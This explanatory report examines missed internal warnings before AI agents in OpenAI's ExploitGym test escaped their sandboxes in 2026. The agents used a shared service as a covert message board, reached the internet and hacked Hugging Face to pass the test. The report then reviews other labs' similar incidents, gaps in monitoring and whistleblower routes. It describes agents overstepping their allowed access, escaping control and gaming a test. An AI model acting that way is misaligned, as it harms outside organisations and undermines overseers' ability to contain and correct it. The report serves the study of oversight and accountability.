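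The same reasoning applies to a company's own rules. Equifax set its 48-hour deadline for patching Struts before the main attack began, so knowledge of the breach cannot have influenced it. A missed deadline shows that a company was not doing what it had decided was necessary. It does not prove that the delay caused the harm, and many companies that are never breached miss their deadlines too.

A warning that never reached anyone with the authority to act is also a failure, whatever that person would have decided. Senior managers at SingHealth's contractor never had the chance to weigh the failed logins. Investigators can establish from documents and testimony whether a message arrived, without estimating a probability. They still have to explain why this warning, out of hundreds, should have gone further, using only facts available at the time, such as the repeated failed logins.

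Hindsight also has little bearing on whether a decision needs another look once one of its stated reasons no longer holds. When CyberArk published the AD FS weakness, one of Microsoft's stated reasons for its decision no longer applied, so Microsoft needed to reconsider then, whether or not anyone went on to exploit the weakness.

The claim that a warning was obvious is the hardest to defend. An investigator could test it by mixing the disputed alert with others from the same week, giving them to analysts who do not know which one preceded the breach, and asking which they would pursue. If most of the analysts would also have closed the alert, the original decision was probably reasonable. Telling reviewers to beware of hindsight is unlikely to work, as it did not work on Kamin and Rachlinski's students. In experiments that reduced the bias, participants had to write down reasons why events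 might have turned out differently.

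## Missed warnings inside AI companies

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a break-in. Staff at OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own AI models, which had got out of a security test.

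People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in. OpenAI described what they saw in a technical report on 26 August, so the basic facts are the company's own admissions, not allegations by former staff. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Three missed chances

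The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave it to agents, models that use tools and work through long tasks without a person directing each step. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no permitted way to reach the internet or the agents in other sandboxes. But all the agents could install software from one shared internal service. Large numbers of them used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet, where they attacked Hugging Face in search of ways to pass the test.

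The first chance came around 26 May, during earlier training runs, when an internal team saw an agent using the shared service as an improvised message board. The team also saw internet access that the company did not allow. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told, but the leaders who handled security incidents still did not know about the message board in early July. Similarly, at Capita, the results of penetration tests stayed in the business units that had ordered them.

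On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Target's staff had made a comparable judgement about the thieves' activity in 2013, but OpenAI's responders had less excuse in one respect, because they had correctly worked out much of what was happening.

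The third chance came after the agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The repair was competent, and rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But the leaders in charge did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

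Ireland's health service made the same kind of mistake in 2021, when its security team responded to reports of malicious software by asking for the servers to be restarted. OpenAI's staff did much more, but they too dealt with the damaged machine without fixing the cause.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next | Days before the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | The observation did not reach the leaders of incident response | 46 |
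| 27 June | On-call responders | They advised that the run need not stop | 14 |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July | 6 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of it only after a 19 July alert about something else the agents were doing inside OpenAI's own network.

Nobody seems to have put the three observations together. The team in May knew that agents could contact one another and get onto the internet. The responders in June knew that agents were exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network during a hacking test, and those in July knew that the shared service had an unauthorised administrator. Anyone who knew all three would have had good reason to doubt that repairing one service was enough. In the same way, SolarWinds staff in 2020 treated two customers'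 reports of strange behaviour as separate incidents.

### Was it reasonable to let the run continue?

The on-call staff on 27 June did not know how the incident would end. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, so the staff had no precedent to learn from. They also had an innocent explanation for the activity, much as analysts elsewhere close many alerts because an administrator was doing legitimate work. Here the legitimate work was a hacking test, which should produce activity that looks like hacking.

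A calculation with invented figures shows how much that explanation can account for. Suppose that agents escape their sandboxes in 1% of test runs, and that network scanning sets off an alert in 90% of those runs and 30% of the others. An alert then raises the chance of an escape from 1% to only about 3%. Suppose the responders also find supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, which happens in 50% of runs with an escape and 1% of the others. The chance rises to about 60%. The two signs may not be independent, which would lower that figure. Even so, the message board was much stronger evidence than the alert that led responders to it.

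Stopping probably would not have been very expensive either. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July. If a pause that long cost $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and had a 50% chance of preventing $20 million of harm, it would have been worthwhile as long as the risk of that harm was above 2%.

But the even chance may be too high, because the pause in July did not prevent the breach. A pause helps only if someone uses it to find out why the agents are behaving as they are. On 27 June, calling in a researcher who studied the models' behaviour might have been more useful than stopping the run and patching the service a week sooner.

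OpenAI's handling of the May sighting is easier to criticise. The team saw internet access that OpenAI's own rules prohibited, so it was clear that a safeguard had failed without anyone estimating the chance of a disaster. OpenAI may have a good explanation for what happened to that observation, but it has not published one.

### When the danger comes from the company's own product

In an ordinary breach, defenders have to find an intruder and force them out. OpenAI had built these intruders, was running them on its own computers and could shut them down. That should have made containment easier. But raising an alarm also meant interrupting the company's own research, whereas nobody at SingHealth wanted the attackers to continue.

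Shutting down a run does not always end the danger. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material that earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access. OpenAI eventually disabled the whole test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

The harm also fell outside the company. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Of the earlier events, the outage drew the strongest response, and it had stopped OpenAI's own staff from working. A company that ranks incidents by damage to its own systems will give a low rank to an agent that quietly gets onto the internet, even though the agent may go on to harm someone outside the company.

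OpenAI says the response was poor because agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder who finds a compromised server will ask how the attacker got in and which passwords to change, while an alignment researcher, who works on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, will ask why the model tried to get in and whether it will try again. In July the security staff answered their own questions well, but they restarted the tests before anyone had answered the alignment questions.

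This explanation is only partly convincing. An unauthorised administrator on an internal server and prohibited internet access are both familiar kinds of security incident, and OpenAI treated the first as one on 5 July. Only the messages between agents were new. SingHealth's staff had no shared idea of what counted as a reportable incident, even though the attack on them was of a well-known kind, so the lack of a category is not unique to AI. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate such behaviour and who may stop a run.

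A more serious difference is that OpenAI's agents moved much faster than SingHealth's attackers, who spent about ten months in the network before taking any patient records. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after testing restarted, then went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A warning that took a week to reach a senior manager would have been in time at SingHealth, but not at OpenAI once testing had resumed.

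### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, with slightly different wording. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the signals "should have" done so.

"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while using "should" admits that one was due. OpenAI was also plainer about the cause in the blog post, where it said that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident. In the technical report, it said it was still looking closely at the practices that had shaped its response.

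The difference may only mean that different people edited the two texts. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, and technical experts, including CrowdStrike, assisted them. Woods and colleagues found this arrangement common after American breaches. A cautious lawyer would prefer "could", but no public evidence shows that a lawyer chose the word.

Both sentences also begin with hindsight, which weakens the admission. If a signal looks important only in hindsight, the staff who passed over it did nothing wrong at the time. The word "should" is easiest to defend for the internet access in May, which broke the rules regardless of what followed.

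No outside investigator has yet published an examination of how the staff handled these signals. OpenAI brought in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they were assigned to review the period from 7 to 13 July. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but that virtually everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

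On either version, their remit excluded the May sighting, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The longer period included the 27 June alert, but their questions were about what the agents did, not what the staff decided. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their position. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. They also admitted that some of their judgement calls were affected because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

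The account of the missed chances therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is credible on what the staff saw, since the company had no reason to invent three embarrassing episodes. It gives much less detail on why the staff acted as they did. A committee of inquiry with the powers of Singapore's would have questioned the on-call staff and their managers under oath to find out.

### Two emails about monitoring

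Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had raised a related problem in an email to top executives, saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times broke the story on 29 September. According to Business Standard's reprint of the Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees said that the company added no security protocols afterwards.

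The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper's reporters saw the messages. That makes this evidence stronger than Andrew Harris's account of his meetings at Microsoft, which rests mostly on his memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards still depends on the employees' word.

OpenAI's account supports the substance of their complaint. Before the incident, the company used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks the reasoning a model writes as it works. This monitoring covered many of the company's most important training runs and most of the coding that agents did for staff. OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that the monitors did not run on the tests that led to the breach. The two employees may have meant another kind of monitoring, but the gap was in the area they had complained about.

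OpenAI also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because the company tested the monitors on records of the incident after using what it learned from the investigation to make them better at detecting this type of behaviour. They might do worse on unfamiliar behaviour. An earlier alert would also have gone to a response team that had already seen the message board once and let the run continue.

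The executives' reason only partly fits what happened later. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date to meet. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, and the deadline may have been for that model or an earlier one. Companies run such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so rushing the tests to meet a release date weakens one check on whether the model will be safe to release by then.

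OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had dedicated channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. His remarks appear in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its CISO, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

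A channel for raising concerns might not have helped these two employees. They had already reached top executives and received a clear answer, as Harris eventually did at Microsoft. They lacked someone who had the authority to weigh the release date against the risk but was not also responsible for meeting that date.

### The 2023 theft and Aschenbrenner's memo

Older complaints at OpenAI were about outsiders breaking in rather than models escaping. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of the company's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees that April but not the public, who learned of the theft from The New York Times in July 2024. The newspaper reported that executives had kept it private because the hacker took no information about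 customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Some employees instead concluded that if one person could read the forum, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that worked on controlling future AI systems, wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. By his account, he first showed it to colleagues and a few senior people. After what he called a major security incident, he sent it to members of the board.

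OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He said that this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive first.

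OpenAI said it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the 2023 theft and told the board about it before he joined, so that theft probably did not prompt his memo.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee may give an accurate warning and also break a confidentiality rule, and a manager who dislikes the warning may enforce the rule more strictly than usual. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar documents with outsiders but had not criticised the company. That information is not public.

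The dispute does not settle whether the memo was correct. Later reporting suggests that Aschenbrenner was not alone in raising security concerns. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

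Their most specific complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone who could open it could read about many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Managers had reasonably accepted this risk in 2022, but it had since grown without anyone changing the system, as can happen with any accepted risk that nobody reviews.

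OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. It said the main store does not hold model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so part of the complaint may be out of date.

Internal discussions may have remained exposed, however. Independent security researchers told The New York Times in 2026 that they had recently found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, the same kind of material the hacker took in 2023. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports, while Pusateri said the company acts immediately on flaws that researchers submit. The researchers were outsiders, so their reports were not internal warnings, and no evidence shows that the bugs were in the system the hacker entered.

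Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In an account published by AsiaOne, one person familiar with the matter said that a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, the month after the Hugging Face breach. If that is accurate, OpenAI could spare the engineers once its leaders saw a convincing reason to do so.

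### Three dismissals in October 2026

A dispute much like Aschenbrenner's followed in the autumn. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reported that three former safety researchers said OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI denied the firings were connected with safety and said an internal investigation had uncovered a significant breach.

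The public has little evidence for deciding between these allegations and the denial, but colleagues will draw conclusions before any court does. People usually keep quiet because they think speaking up is futile or fear being punished for it. Within two weeks, an OpenAI employee could have found both reasons in the news, which reported two emails that went unheeded and three dismissals that looked like punishment. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, it would need to explain them well enough that staff could distinguish raising a concern from leaking a document.

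### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and found that Claude models had gained unintended access to the systems of three organisations. By 10 September the company had found a fourth case of unauthorised access, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

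Anthropic found the first three cases because a competitor's trouble prompted it to look. No earlier signal had led the company to recognise them, although an employee or a tool may have picked one up, as happened at OpenAI. The evidence was in Anthropic's own test records. Equifax was in a similar position in 2017, when its staff noticed an intrusion within hours of being able to see network traffic again.

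According to 杨, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their most capable systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. If the companies did not know, any internal warning had failed to reach the people in charge. Either their tools recorded nothing, in which case they need better monitoring, or staff saw something and did not pursue it, as happened at OpenAI.

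These disclosures are a poor basis for ranking the four companies. 杨 reported that OpenAI had the most incidents of this kind, more than ten, and that experts considered some of them the most troubling. OpenAI's safeguards may be worse, but a company that searches its records more thoroughly and publishes more will also appear to have more incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group and has long criticised the company, blamed its poor security and careless training of its models, but added that its competitors were not much better.

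## Where AI company staff can take a concern

The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about monitoring took the most direct route available, and the executives turned them down. Staff in that position can also go to a compliance team, a board committee, outside evaluators working on site, a regulator or the press. Each route accepts concerns only under certain conditions, and a concern about a weak safeguard can fail to meet several of those conditions.

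Suppose a security engineer thinks a planned test run is poorly contained because the AI agents will share a service that could give them a way onto the internet. The team running the test has heard the objection and disagrees. The engineer can't show that anyone has broken a law or that harm is imminent.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It distinguishes misconduct (a breach of law or company policy, or a workplace hazard) from "AI safety concerns" (good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society). Its examples of safety concerns include weak monitoring and gaps in launch processes. The engineer's concern would qualify, because the policy requires only a reasonable belief that a concern deserves more attention.

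OpenAI prefers staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues first, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time or write anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

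That check mainly covers who made the decision and what they knew. If the managers of the run listened to the engineer and chose to go ahead, Compliance could conclude that the right people had decided and take no further action. It might have treated the email about monitoring the same way, since top executives had already considered it.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns. An employee with a safety concern could get the misconduct targets applied by alleging that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, but that would turn a technical disagreement into an accusation against a colleague.

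OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. Its policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so people could dispute whether a bad review that follows a complaint is allowed. A company's promise may also be hard to enforce. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.

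Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also criticized OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against them. It noted that staff who lost their jobs could lose large future payouts as well. Compliance now manages the process, which is an improvement only if Compliance is more independent than the lawyers were. Staff still risk losing the payouts.

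### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, introduced the Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends safeguards and could tell OpenAI's leaders that the engineer is right, but it could not overrule their decisions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, has more power. It can demand information from the company's leaders, require the company to reduce a risk, and halt the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's authority over safety.

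The engineer would have to rely on the committee's general authority over safety and security, because a test run is not a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, argues that this authority covers the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the Hugging Face breach, such as whether to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing. The group calls safety the one narrow area in which the OpenAI non-profit kept total control. It has an interest in reading the commitments broadly, but the committee could do little to reduce risk if its authority applied only to releases.

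Getting a concern to the committee is harder because, under the policy, Compliance decides whether it goes that far. An employee could write to a director instead, but Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had already lost their jobs when they addressed an open letter to the committee, the advisory group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

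### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists separate routes for different subjects: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the company's commitments to assess and limit the risks of its models. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

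An engineer at Anthropic who was worried about poor containment in a test run would have no incident to report to the emergency system. They could raise the concern in the forum, but only as a suggestion. They could use the anonymous channel only if the poor containment broke one of the commitments, so they would first have to find that commitment and argue that the test run broke it.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies and recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more. Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI welcomed it but stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not made public.

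When AIWI reviewed the industry, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their own whistleblowing policies. Google has a general code of conduct and a helpline, but outsiders can't tell how the helpline handles a technical concern that doesn't involve a broken rule. Publishing a policy matters less to staff, who can read the internal version, than to anyone trying to judge whether it works, but it may help staff too. AIWI reports having evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

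### METR's staff at Anthropic

An outside evaluator based at the company could hear concerns that managers have dismissed. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that also examined the Hugging Face incident. The team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

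METR's first project at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it was asking how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Answering those questions is different from bringing METR a complaint about something else. The engineer's concern would fit better in an assessment of Anthropic's safeguards, though even then METR could only report what it found, since it has no authority to stop a run.

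Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The company used its powers much more heavily on the later project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important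 evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public might therefore hear a warning about containment without the evidence behind it. The warning would still be useful, because readers would know that an outsider had seen the evidence and was worried. But they could not judge whether the worry was justified, and a company can more easily dismiss a conclusion that nobody else can check.

### OpenAI's four assessors

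In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company named the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

Staff at OpenAI can't speak freely to all four assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it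 expects to deepen these relationships over time.

An engineer on the approved list could explain the containment problem to Apollo directly. If any other engineer tried to, OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it properly began, so this route is of little use to someone who is afraid of being identified.

Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks is reasonable, since an employee can be wrong. In this case, Apollo could perhaps verify the claim by inspecting the service, if its access extended that far.

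The assessors also have narrow remits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. A leaky test environment is relevant to that work but is not its main subject. METR is due to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

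Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the conditions of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment for the project. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was used only internally, so the public would not see a similar finding about a model like it.

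The Safety and Security Committee would see it, because Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. If Transluce's staff learned of the engineer's concern and thought it was relevant to their work, they could raise it with directors without waiting for Compliance to pass it on. That may be the arrangement's most useful feature for an employee, although the concern would have to fit a six-week study of alignment tests.

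OpenAI can also limit what the other assessors publish. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request a delay before publication and the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### When talking to an evaluator is part of the job

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him because of the way he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

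OpenAI had accused all three of mishandling information, but it gave Forlini no specifics and did not link the firings to METR. Another of the three, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff did not complete her request to remove it.

The dispute makes it riskier for other employees to take concerns to the assessors, even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees who don't know which of Korbak's messages went too far, if any did, can't be sure that their own won't. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples of what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission.

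### California's law

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its whistleblower section protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts would also have covered contractors and advisers. A security engineer who works on containment probably qualifies, but a programmer who notices a gap in containment may not.

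The law protects reports that the company has violated this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, including a model escaping its developer's control.

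The engineer would struggle with the first. Even the Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. The engineer could argue that the next escape might be much worse, but would need reasons specific to this run.

The second kind is more promising. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from using models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose and covers loss of control. If OpenAI had promised in it to isolate test agents in a particular way, a run without that isolation could violate state law. The engineer would find a violation much harder to show if OpenAI had made only a vague promise to manage risk appropriately.

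An employee with reasonable cause to believe there is such a danger or violation can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, which requires only a good-faith belief. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

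If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. That would help the employee in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. But METR and Apollo are not on the act's list of recipients, so a conversation with an embedded assessor would not by itself be protected.

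OpenAI tells staff that they may use the attorney general's hotline without informing the company first. This applies to everyone covered by its policy, including contractors, but a contractor who suffered retaliation could not sue under SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which may suit the engineer better. That law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee normally has to make a good-faith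 effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, and the engineer has already done that.

Illinois also has a general law that protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. Its new AI law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A yearly audit is too slow to stop a run that lasts a few days, but it might uncover a pattern of weak containment.

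No federal whistleblower law applies specifically to AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. The engineer is worried about a model escaping rather than being stolen, so the concern would have to qualify as a substantial and specific danger. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

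### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to one of these companies can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others. A reasonable suspicion of a likely breach is enough, but the engineer would need to connect the test to a duty in the act.

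The most relevant duty is to assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models. But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an investigator might decide that the engineer's run falls within that exemption, especially if the model is a prototype. Protection also depends on where the engineer works, because the directive works through the national laws of member states. An engineer in Dublin has much firmer protection than one in San Francisco who sends the same report.

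The directive also sets deadlines for responding to European staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities have similar deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. If the engineer worked for OpenAI in Europe and could present the concern as a potential breach of EU law, the company would have to respond by a fixed date, which it does not promise to do for safety concerns elsewhere.

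### How long an answer takes

Few of these routes require anyone to respond within four days, the time OpenAI's agents took to break into Hugging Face after testing resumed.

| Route | Would it accept the engineer's concern? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Compliance team | Yes | None for safety concerns |
| Anthropic's general forum | Yes, as a suggestion | None announced |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Perhaps, but OpenAI must know first unless it has approved the employee | No duty to reply |
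| California's anonymous internal channel | Only if the engineer believes there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Monthly updates |
| Internal report under EU law | Only as a suspected breach of EU law | Seven days to acknowledge, then three months |

If the engineer filed a report under California's law on the morning the run began, the first required update could arrive weeks after the run had ended, and directors might not hear of the report for three months. The formal routes are better suited to reporting a pattern, such as a company repeatedly starting tests before anyone has checked the sandboxes. To stop a particular run, someone close to it needs the authority to pause it.

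### Going public

A public resignation letter can get attention faster than any of these procedures. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI, and posted a letter on X. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) also linked lawmakers' calls for new rules to his warning that AI could escape human control.

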